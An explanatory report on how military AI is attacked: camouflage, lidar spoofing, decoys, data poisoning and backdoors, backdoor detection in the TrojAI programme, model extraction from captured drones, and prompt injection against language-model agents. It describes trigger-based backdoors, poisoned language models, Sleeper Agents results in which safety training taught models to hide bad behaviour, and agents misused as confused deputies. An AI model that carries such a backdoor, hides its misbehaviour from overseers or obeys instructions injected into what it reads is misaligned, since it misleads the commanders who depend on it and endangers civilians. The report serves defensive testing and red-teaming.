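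Even tests described as "real-world" can leave out most of these difficulties. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) tested printed patterns on 1:24 scale model cars. A model five metres away fills as much of the picture as a full-size car at 120 metres, so this is a reasonable way to test different angles. However, it doesn't test the effect of dust and haze over 120 metres, or the difficulty of painting an actual car.

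Other sensors are a further obstacle for attackers, because a pattern of visible colours may have no effect on a thermal camera. Attackers can design for heat as well. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* describes earlier work by Zhu and colleagues, who made clothing with patches of aerogel, an insulating material, in a pattern resembling a QR code. The clothing fooled thermal detectors even when the wearer moved. But to fool a camera and a thermal detector at once, an attacker needs a single covering that works on both. For this reason, Shaza Arif, writing in The Forge, an Australian military journal, recommends that armed forces rely on different and independent types of sensor.

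### Jamming and spoofing

An opponent can also interfere with the sensor directly. Spoofing may be harder for the system to notice than jamming, because it supplies false information that can look normal instead of blocking information. A vehicle that receives counterfeit satellite-navigation signals can drive off its route while its instruments show it on course. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey of attacks, describes an experiment in which a projector caused a vehicle's camera to register false traffic signs.

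*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) reports on interviews and a workshop with experts about how an adversary would counter military AI. The experts included blinding the sensors on surveillance platforms in their short list of the most likely actions. This is expert opinion about future wars, but it is consistent with the history of electronic warfare, in which attacking the receiver has usually been easier than attacking whatever interprets the signal.

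The most thorough published trials of sensor spoofing concern lidar. A lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional picture made of points. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains that an attacker's pulses arrive through the same channel as real reflections, and the sensor accepts them as legitimate. An attacker can use this to add false objects to the picture or remove real ones.

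Until recently, researchers had shown lidar spoofing only at short range and on slow or stationary vehicles. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), built a device that tracks a moving car's lidar and keeps a laser pointed at it. On a private road, they placed a pedestrian beside the driving lane and the device ten metres from the pedestrian. A car with a lidar on its roof approached at speeds of up to 60 km/h, and the attack began when it was about 110 metres away. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds and measured how often the attack hid the pedestrian from detection software.

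The tests used two lidars. The second, the AT128, has pulse fingerprinting, which helps a lidar tell its own pulses from others. These are the results at 60 km/h, alongside how often the software detected the pedestrian without an attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon: detected without attack | Livox Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
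| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

The Livox result is strong evidence because the software nearly always found the pedestrian without the attack and almost never found them with it, at least until the car was 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting the driver's or computer's reaction time, so detection at that point would probably come too late. Speed made no obvious difference to the attack. The AT128 result is harder to interpret at short range because the software missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack.

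No self-driving software controlled the car in these fast trials. The researchers tested the attack on such software separately, using a small vehicle running a popular open-source driving program. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car without interference, but drove into it at 5 km/h under attack. In another test, at 15 km/h, a false wall stopped the vehicle and kept it stationary for as long as the attack lasted. To hide an object, the attacker has to maintain the deception until it is too late to brake, while a false obstacle can cause hard braking after only a few frames.

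The false wall needed an older lidar with a predictable scanning pattern, and newer models defeat that method by varying the timing of their pulses. The attack that hides objects also leaves a distinctive scatter of random points, which Sato and colleagues think software could detect easily. A vehicle could then respond by slowing down. That is a sensible precaution on a straight road in peacetime, but it may let an ambusher slow a military convoy by pointing a laser at it.

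An attacker can also falsify lidar signals to mislead a vehicle about its position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports a successful attack on a robot that used lidar to work out its location over a long journey. A vehicle that switches from satellite navigation to lidar to escape jamming would therefore still rely on a signal that an enemy can falsify.

### Decoys and saturation

Decoys can waste much of a system's ammunition even when it classifies most objects correctly. Suppose an automated defence faces ten real targets and thirty decoys, and fires once at 90 percent of the real targets and once at 30 percent of the decoys. It fires nine shots at real targets and wastes nine on decoys, yet it has classified 30 of the 40 objects correctly (nine real targets and 21 decoys), an accuracy of 75 percent.

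Adding more decoys makes the difference starker.

| Decoys | Shots at real targets | Shots at decoys | Objects classified correctly | Shots wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 30 | 9 | 9 | 75% | 50% |
| 90 | 9 | 27 | 72% | 75% |
| 270 | 9 | 81 | 71% | 90% |

As the enemy buys more decoys, accuracy levels off near 70 percent because the system correctly ignores 70 percent of them, but the share of wasted shots keeps rising. The enemy achieves this without improving the decoys or learning anything new about the recogniser. Each decoy draws an average of 0.3 shots, so it costs the defender more than the enemy whenever its price is less than 30 percent of the price of a missile, even before counting the real targets that survive.

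Those survivors appear when ammunition runs short. If the defence in the original example has only ten missiles and fires at random among the 18 objects it has classed as targets, it will hit five real targets on average, assuming every missile hits what it is fired at. A stricter setting might engage 70 percent of the real targets and 10 percent of the decoys. The defence would then fire seven missiles at real targets instead of five, and the other three at decoys. With plenty of missiles, the original setting is better because it engages nine real targets instead of seven. The right setting depends on how many missiles are left and how many decoys the enemy has brought, and a test with unlimited ammunition and no decoys would not show the effect of either.

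A human check helps only if there is time for it. If an operator needs 20 seconds to examine each alert, the 18 alerts take six minutes, while the nine real ones alone would take three. Saturation exploits limits on both time and ammunition. Kunertova describes drone swarms as an attempt to overwhelm defences with many cheap aircraft and leave less time to respond. A swarm can succeed even if the defence identifies every drone correctly, because ten missiles can't stop twenty drones if each missile destroys only one.

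### Camouflage against AI-enabled drones in Ukraine

Jamming helped push drone designers towards AI. A drone that depends on a radio link is useless once a jammer cuts the link, so developers on both sides have worked on drones that can finish an attack alone. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian drone, the Tyuvik, whose developers say it can strike a target on its own after an operator has chosen it. An army that can't jam such a drone has more reason to try to confuse its camera.

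Russia had already been trying something similar with its aircraft. From about August 2023, images showed bombers with old tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on top, as TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports. Her remark is the closest there is to official confirmation that the trick affects AI, but she was speaking of models in general and did not say that any Ukrainian missile had missed because of it. A missile that compares its camera view with a stored picture may not use machine learning at all.

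Russian forces also painted outlines of aircraft on their airfields. Justin Bronk, an airpower analyst, inferred that the likely aim was to draw off attack drones that use simple image recognition, according to RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024). The outlines might also have been meant to fool people looking at satellite images, though a careful analyst would probably notice that they cast no shadows.

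In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian trucks painted in bold black and white stripes, and later in swirling patterns. The paint was apparently meant to counter the Hornet, an American-made drone that Ukraine uses against supply trucks far behind the front. RFE/RL reports that AI may flag an object for the Hornet's operator, who selects it, and the drone then completes the attack. The paint could make it harder for the software to recognise a truck during the search. It would probably be less useful once the operator has selected the truck, because the drone then only needs to follow it, and bold stripes might even make that easier. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, also thinks the paint is mainly meant to defeat the search.

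Nobody quoted in these reports gives strike rates for striped and plain trucks. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that the paint may be more effective than many people realise, because the trucks no longer look like the images the software learned from. A Russian military blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026) doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms. A Ukrainian officer quoted by UNITED24 Media (2026) said it would not stop Ukrainian forces from burning the trucks, but he would have had good reason to say this even if the paint were working.

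Ordinary coverings such as nets and branches lowered the detector's score by about 30 points, which makes Humphreys's view plausible. However, Stein and colleagues recovered nearly half of the lost performance with 1,080 artificial images made from existing photographs. This casts some doubt on his estimate that Ukraine would need thousands of pictures of striped vehicles to retrain its software. Stripes are simple to draw, so developers might be able to prepare for many patterns before meeting them. But new patterns are also quick to paint, and a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that both sides are continuously adapting.

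Striped paint makes a truck more conspicuous to people, so it could increase the danger to the driver if a person is watching the drone's video. Newdick suggests that developers could also train a drone to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, and notes that infrared sensors may be less affected by the paint. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) states that remote human operators still fly the drones, which limits what the Ukrainian cases can show about AI acting alone.

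Retraining could put civilians at risk. Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted by Modern Ghana, warns that a system trained too aggressively to recognise stripes might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Ukraine is attacking trucks on roads that civilians also use. By painting its trucks, Russia could push Ukrainian developers towards software that misses fewer military vehicles but mistakes more civilian vehicles for military ones.

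### Decoys in the 2026 Iran war

The evidence from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel is weaker, and some of it is fake. The National's *Inflatable tanks and cardboard ayatollahs* (2026) found that a widely shared video of an inflatable Iranian tank was made with AI. *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base* (Islam, 2026) traced a picture of painted jets to Google's AI tools, and Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no evidence for the accompanying claim that Iran had admitted using painted decoys.

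On 4 March, the Israeli military published a genuine video of what it described as a strike on an Iranian Mi-17 helicopter, but whether the helicopter was real remains in dispute. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* reports that some viewers thought it was a painting on the ground, while others argued from the movement of the smoke that it was real. SEE Check's *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI* (2026) found no official confirmation that it was a decoy. Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) claims that American strikes hit decoys, abandoned boats and empty crates, but Press TV is an Iranian state broadcaster.

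There is better evidence that the American side used decoys. *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage of an American decoy that flies like a small missile and imitates an aircraft on radar. The wreckage shows that American forces launched the decoy, but not whether Iranian air defences reacted to it or used AI. Before the war began, Israeli generals used a simpler deception, keeping their cars out of their usual parking spaces at military headquarters in case Iranian spotters were watching, according to NPR Illinois' *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026).

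## Virtual exploitation through data, models and software

Nets, paint and decoys change the input to a finished system. An opponent can also attack the model by altering its training data, the file that stores it or the software around it. An opponent may also learn enough about the model to practise against it without altering anything.

Security specialists sort these attacks by what the owner loses. Attacks on integrity make a system give wrong answers, attacks on confidentiality reveal secrets, and attacks on availability stop it from working. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) gives military examples of all three. Corrupted training data could lead a system to mistake friendly forces for hostile ones, an intruder could infer classified data from a model trained on it, and ransomware could disable the software that manages supplies.

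### From collection to use

Many people handle a model before a soldier uses it. The table follows a hypothetical vehicle recogniser through its life cycle. It draws mainly on Smith and colleagues, whose red-team method covers both the model and the software around it.

| Stage | What an intruder could change | What an intruder could learn | What a tester should examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Pictures, or the vehicles in them | Which targets interest the developer | The origin of each file, and any change since |
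| Labelling | The names attached to pictures, including test pictures | The categories the system will use | A random sample, against independent labels |
| Training | Code, settings or parameters | The design and its known weaknesses | The code, and whether an independent rerun gives similar results |
| Packaging | The model file, software libraries or alert thresholds | The parameters | Settings, and known flaws in the libraries |
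| Delivery | The whole package | The parameters, and which units receive them | Whether the installed files match the approved ones |
| Updates | New training examples or a replacement model | Which weaknesses the developer has fixed | Each new version, including its new data |
| Use | Inputs and stored results | The system's answers to chosen inputs | Access controls, query limits and logs |

Much of the data comes from sources the developer doesn't control. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes a weakness in large public datasets whose files sit on many different servers. When a web domain's registration lapses, a stranger can buy the domain and supply different files to the next developer who downloads the dataset. Developers can detect the switch if they have a digital fingerprint of each original file, but this won't help if the original was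 already corrupt.

People who work on the model have easier access. Reese and colleagues cite a news report that an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance sabotaged model training by manipulating code. Kunertova considers people the most vulnerable element of military AI, more so than the data, algorithms or computers, because they already fall for phishing and other deceptions.

An attacker can also change a setting without altering the model. Suppose the recogniser reports a vehicle when its confidence exceeds 0.5. Raising that threshold to 0.95 would leave many vehicles unreported, and a tester who examined only the model would find nothing wrong. Smith and colleagues therefore want testers to examine configuration files, stored data and every point where data passes from one program to another.

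The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of their Air Force study, recommends separating training data from operational networks so that an intruder in one can't reach the other. But this slows retraining on fresh data from the field, which is how a model keeps up with a changing enemy. The enemy can also influence that data by choosing what to show the sensors.

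Testers often receive only the documentation and the deployed system. Smith and colleagues rate the training data, evaluation data, source code and trained model as critical to a full assessment. They want the final report to state what the testers could not assess because they lacked materials.

### How poisoning creates a backdoor

Data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data so that the model later misbehaves. In the crudest form of attack, someone mislabels many examples and the model gets worse overall, which an ordinary test should reveal. A backdoor is more selective and makes the model misbehave only on certain inputs.

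An attacker could secretly add pictures of tanks with a yellow square on the hull, all labelled as lorries, to an image recogniser's training data. The model would still learn what a tank looks like from thousands of ordinary pictures, but it would also learn to classify anything with a yellow square as a lorry. In wartime, the attacker would paint yellow squares on its tanks. Unlike an adversarial pattern on a vehicle, which exploits a weakness that arose by accident in training, this attack uses a weakness that the attacker created and knows how to trigger.

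Reese and colleagues trace backdoors in image recognition to *BadNets*, which presented a classifier with a backdoor that made it misread stop signs carrying a simple visual trigger. The backdoor could survive retraining for a new task, so a buyer who adapts a downloaded model may inherit its backdoor.

Later researchers made poisoning harder to spot. In some attacks, every label is correct and no picture looks suspicious. In others, the trigger is an ordinary object, such as a red car, so the attacker only has to mislabel some pictures, not alter them. An attacker who can edit a model's parameters may need very little data. One method planted backdoors in language models using 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. The triggers often worked nearly 100 percent of the time, and the models' normal performance barely dropped.

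### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Let a be the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures, b its accuracy on pictures with the trigger, and r the share of test pictures that have the trigger. The test score is:

(1 − r) × a + r × b

If no test picture contains the trigger, the score equals the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. A model that is 95 percent accurate on ordinary pictures therefore scores 95 percent, whether its accuracy on pictures with the trigger is 95 percent or zero. Adding a million more ordinary pictures would make the estimate of ordinary accuracy more precise but provide no information about accuracy on pictures with the trigger. Even if one test picture in a thousand contained the trigger and the model got all of those wrong, the score would fall only to about 94.9 percent.

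A tester has almost no chance of guessing the trigger without some guidance. A black-and-white patch of six pixels by six can have 2^36 patterns, or about 69 billion, before counting colours, sizes and positions. Image models sometimes react to patterns that resemble the trigger, which makes it easier to find. Language models can be more exact. In experiments described below, phrases similar to the trigger usually failed to set off the backdoor, so a tester could try a phrase close to the trigger and see only normal behaviour.

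### How few documents can poison a language model

Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of this text to poison a model, which would make larger models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre.

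Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it.

For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1 percent, as earlier work assumed, would have had to insert about 155,000 documents of the same length. A larger training set therefore does little to weaken the attack, and it gives an attacker more places to insert poisoned documents.

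The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models (trained them further for a particular purpose). They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000. This may be more relevant to armed forces, which are more likely to fine-tune an existing language model than to train one from scratch.

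The result has limits, because the models were far smaller than the largest in use today and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that users would notice. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. But Reese and colleagues point to *Sleeper Agents*, in which backdoors survived standard safety training, and training against attacks sometimes taught the model to hide its bad behaviour better. Those backdoors were not planted during the initial training, so neither study shows how long a backdoor from poisoned web text would last.

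### What TrojAI found about detecting backdoors

The most extensive public tests of backdoor detection come from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. Reese and colleagues wrote its final report. Test teams led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology produced 19,264 models, about half with backdoors, which the programme called trojans. Research teams submitted detection software, and the testers ran it on models that the researchers had never seen.

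One of the two main methods, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but it became much less effective on large models. It works better when the tester can compare the suspect model with the original it was made from, which is a good reason for buyers to demand the original.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers to find a small pattern that makes the model give the same wrong answer on many different inputs. The software calculates which changes push the model towards that answer, so it doesn't have to try billions of patterns at random. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful method.

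They scored the detectors by AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect detector would score 1. These are the best trigger-inversion results in some of the rounds.

| Task of the tested models | Date of round | Models in the test | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
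| Judging the sentiment of text | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Object detection | February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Spotting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

The object-detection scores are encouraging for buyers of vehicle recognisers, although the test models weren't military ones. The perfect score on language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test had only 12 models. BAIT, one of the winning methods, has broader support, with an average AUC of 0.98 in its developers' own tests on 125 language models. BAIT looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries different opening words and checks whether the model's continuation is suspiciously predictable, as it might be if someone had trained the model to repeat a fixed sentence. BAIT could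 therefore miss a backdoor that made a model give subtly worse advice, because there would be no fixed sentence to find.

The language-model detectors also did worse on less reliable backdoors. The April 2024 test included only trojaned models whose triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on models whose triggers worked less often, and in the worst case performance fell to roughly the level of guessing. The drop was smaller in an earlier round on question-answering models, where weaker triggers typically lowered AUC by less than 0.05. But a trigger doesn't have to work every time to be useful to an attacker, since an army with a hundred tanks would benefit from one that hid thirty.

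Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, so an alarm was more likely to be correct there than it would be in practice. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. If half of 1,000 models are trojaned, it flags 450 trojaned models and 50 clean ones, so 90 percent of its alarms are correct. If only 10 of the 1,000 are trojaned, it flags 9 trojaned models and 99 clean ones, so about 8 percent of its alarms are correct. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild, and TrojAI's detectors found no coordinated attacks among models in public repositories. A buyer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and a clean result as only modest reassurance.

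Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. A model may learn to associate cows with grass because most pictures of cows contain grass. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural trojans" and warn that attackers can sometimes exploit them just as they would a planted trojan. A red team therefore needs to know how much damage a shortcut can do, even if nobody planted it.

### Poisoning without breaking in

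In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the army researchers Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell imagine an adversary that knows the United States is collecting pictures of its armoured vehicles to train a recogniser. In peacetime, the adversary paints a red star on every vehicle it thinks is under surveillance, so the recogniser learns to identify enemy armour by its red stars. When war begins, the adversary sends out vehicles without stars. It could also paint stars on civilian vehicles so that the recogniser identifies them as military.

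The article compares data poisoning to Operation Quicksilver, a deception before the Allied landings in Normandy in 1944. The Allies created a ghost army under General George Patton to mislead the Germans about where to concentrate their defences. This let them influence German analysts' conclusions without entering a German headquarters. In the comparison, the ghost army is the poisoned data, the Germans' analysis is the model, and their choice of where to defend is its output.

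The red star example is hypothetical, and the deception might not work so well in practice. A recogniser may learn the shape of the hull and turret as well as the star, and pictures from old parades or foreign buyers would show the same vehicles without it. The adversary would also have to keep up the deception for as long as the other side was collecting pictures. The paper acknowledges that large deceptions may be harder in today's interconnected society. A less conspicuous change, such as always parking certain launchers beside the same kind of truck, might last longer because nobody would think to remove it from the data.

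The usual checks would not detect the problem, because every picture is genuine, every label is correct and the held-out test pictures have stars too. Testers could edit the stars out of some pictures, add them to pictures of civilian lorries, and measure how much the scores change. They could also test on pictures from other years and sources. The article recommends data management rules to improve the data's integrity and make it more representative, because checking every picture would take too long.

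### Copying a model and learning its secrets

Model extraction means copying a model or learning how it works. An intruder may steal the model file. Otherwise, an attacker can send the model many inputs, record the outputs and train a substitute to reproduce them. The Modern War Institute article describes a battlefield version, in which an enemy sends out different kinds of vehicle and watches which provoke a response. This would be slow and the enemy could lose vehicles, but it requires no access to a computer.

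An enemy with a copy of a drone's detection model can test thousands of camouflage patterns on a computer in private, then paint its vehicles with whichever works best. Without a copy, it would have to test a new pattern by driving a vehicle past the drone, and might lose the vehicle. The copy doesn't have to be exact. The National Academies note that attacks developed on an accessible model may transfer to the real target, as the Fraunhofer camouflage patterns did between related detectors.

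Queries can also reveal training data. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in the training set, often by looking for signs that the model fits it unusually well. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the training examples themselves. The Modern War Institute article gives the hypothetical example of a recogniser trained on classified pictures of an adversary's new weapon. If the adversary discovered that the pictures were in the training set, it would know that the weapon was no longer secret.

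Owners can make these attacks harder by limiting the number of queries or by having the system report only "tank" instead of "tank, 83 percent". But operators may need the percentage to decide whether to trust the report, and query limits may be impractical for a surveillance system that has to process a great many images. Training a model to resist adversarial examples may not help protect confidentiality either. According to the National Academies, too much of this training could make the model more vulnerable to inversion.

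### A captured drone

Capturing a drone may give an enemy both the model file and unlimited chances to query it. Encryption can protect the file, but the Modern War Institute article points out that extraction by querying gets around this, because the attacker only needs to supply inputs and observe outputs. For example, engineers could put the drone on a workbench, show its camera pictures, and record how it responds. The article doesn't describe a real case or estimate how long this would take.

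This possibility weakens the National Academies' reassuring judgment that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against deployed Air Force systems with normal protections. That judgment is reasonable for a model on a guarded server, but less so for a cheap drone that flies over enemy territory and often does not return, especially if every drone in the fleet runs the same model.

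Testers can give a red team one of the drones and measure how much of the model it recovers in a fixed time. They should also find out how quickly the owner would notice the loss and replace the model on the remaining drones. The National Academies suggest considering "battle reserve" models, presumably versions that an armed force keeps out of use until war so the enemy can't study them beforehand. Such a model would have been used less in real conditions, so it would need thorough testing.

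### Adding the AI component to cyber tests

The National Academies advised the Air Force to extend its existing cyber tests with attacks on the AI component's availability, integrity and confidentiality. Testers might overload the vehicle recogniser with images, try to replace its model file, and try to extract its parameters or training data. Because nobody can test every possible breach, the National Academies also recommended "zero trust" security, in which a network keeps checking the identity and permissions of every user and device. At the time, the Pentagon was applying this strategy only to its enterprise systems.

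Kunertova argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability beyond existing cyber risks. This is largely true of how intruders get in, and ordinary cyber teams already know to look for weak passwords and exposed servers. They are less prepared for what an intruder may leave behind, such as a backdoor spread across millions of model parameters, which a reviewer cannot read as they would a malicious line of code.

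For that reason, the National Academies proposed testing the safeguards around a model as well. Testers would make the model fail with a simulated backdoor, then check whether a separate monitor detected the failure. They would not need to guess a real attacker's trigger. However, a monitor that looks for falling performance would have trouble in the field, where it often has no correct answers to compare with the model's.

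Work since 2023 has made parts of this advice more practical. Smith and colleagues published their red-team method later that year, and TrojAI has since tested ways to suppress backdoors, including software that inspects each input and the model's internal response to it. The results below are from one set of tests, which used image classifiers.

| Defence | Trigger still works | Accuracy on ordinary images, trojaned models | Accuracy on ordinary images, clean models |
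|---|---|---|---|
| Removing some of the model's weights | 24% | 71% | 51% |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% |
| Correcting the model's internal response | 7% | 96% | 98% |

Removing weights severely damaged clean models. Correcting the internal response worked much better, but the method had been trained on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with known backdoors, and it also needed 300 reference images. An armed force would have to build a similar collection of classifiers for its own recognisers, and an unfamiliar kind of trigger might still evade the correction. Reese and colleagues consider the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. In 2026 they still recommended that organisations set up a dedicated AI red team or certification body to test models before using them in critical systems.

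## Exploiting language models and agents in command decisions

A growing share of military AI processes written reports about the battlefield rather than sensor data. Language models can condense a day's intelligence into a page or draft plans for a commander. An agent is a language model that chooses its own steps to work through a task, using tools such as databases and messaging software. Mistakes by these systems can do more damage than a drone's failure to detect one truck, because many units may act on the same summary.

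### Language models in the Iran campaign

The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System. The software company Palantir built it to combine intelligence on a single map, where users can pick a target, compare the available weapons and order a strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. All the US combatant commands now use Maven, and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

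Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, according to CSIS. Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* reports that the total reached 13,000 in 38 days and that daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress that Maven had over 50,000 users (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). His count is probably better than CSIS's estimate of roughly 80,000, which assumes that the number of users kept doubling every six months.

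Accounts differ on how much of this work the language models did. A source told CBS News that Anthropic's model Claude mainly sifted and summarised intelligence reports, while people led the targeting. But Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. Accounts also differ on which model was used. CSIS names Anthropic as the supplier of Maven's language features up to that point, but IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says Elon Musk's Grok Helped Deliver 2,000 Iran Strikes* reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credited Grok, a rival model. Testers would need to know which model was used, because some resist manipulation much better than others.

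In June 2026, the Pentagon announced a further step, Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department says the agents do not select or strike targets on their own, and it promises rigorous testing. Agent Network is one of seven priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and had not commented on the projects' status, so outsiders have little evidence with which to judge Agent Network.

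### How an enemy can reach a system it never enters

In Iran, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. An enemy creates much of this material. It can switch on a radar where it has no missiles, hold a false conversation on a radio network it knows is monitored, or let the other side capture a forged order. The false material then enters the system through the owner's own collection channels. There is no public evidence that Iran deceived Maven this way, but armies planted false reports long before computers existed.

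Prompt injection exploits a weakness specific to language models. The model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it has to read as one stream of text, so it may follow an instruction in a captured document as if its owner had written it. A human analyst would recognise such an instruction as a trick. Planted reports and false signals, by contrast, mislead through their content and can fool people as well as software. Unlike data poisoning, prompt injection doesn't require any influence over the model's training.

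Agents increase the risk because they have permission to act. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) compares a manipulated agent to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. An agent that can query databases and send messages keeps those permissions while it reads text from the enemy, so the attacker can exploit them without stealing a password. Wayne Sok, an Army official looking for agents to defend the service's networks, said that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs*).

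An enemy can also do damage without steering the system toward a particular conclusion. Kunertova warns that flooding decision-support systems with noisy data could leave commanders more confused about what is happening.

### A false report from intake to options

In a hypothetical example, an army has hidden a missile battery in a forest and wants its opponent to bomb an abandoned quarry instead. It knows the opponent listens to one of its radio networks, so an officer sends a message over it saying the battery has arrived at the quarry. The opponent uses several AI agents to process intelligence.

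| Stage | What the agents record | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | An intercepted message places a battery at the quarry | The sender may have known that others were listening |
| Summary | A battery has moved to the quarry | The claim rests on one message |
| Search for support | An ally's report and yesterday's summary agree | Both repeat the same message |
| Assessment | Three sources place the battery at the quarry | The sources are not independent |
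| Options | Aircraft already nearby can strike the quarry in 40 minutes | Nobody has seen the battery, and the search of the forest has stopped |

The false corroboration can greatly inflate the staff's estimate. Suppose they initially saw a 20 percent chance that the battery was at the quarry, and that a report placing it there is four times as likely if it is there as if it isn't. One such report raises the chance to 50 percent, and three independent ones raise it to 94 percent. But the three sources here amount to one report, so they justify at most 50 percent. If the enemy would have sent the message wherever the battery was, the message is not evidence and the chance remains 20 percent.

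Each agent in this example passed on a reasonable version of what it received, without following a hidden instruction or making an obvious mistake, but the doubts got lost along the way. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes how an error can gain authority from each agent that relays it. Whether the error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Checks at each handover can catch a badly formatted message but not a false one that is well formatted. Recording where every claim came from would help more, because software could then detect that all three sources lead back to one radio message.

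Human staffs make the same mistake, and prompt injection could make it worse by getting an agent to omit a report that contradicts the false one. Automation also removes people who might have objected. CSIS cites an assessment that an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Most of those 2,000 were presumably not checking sources, but some could have asked where the third report came from.

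### How often prompt injection works

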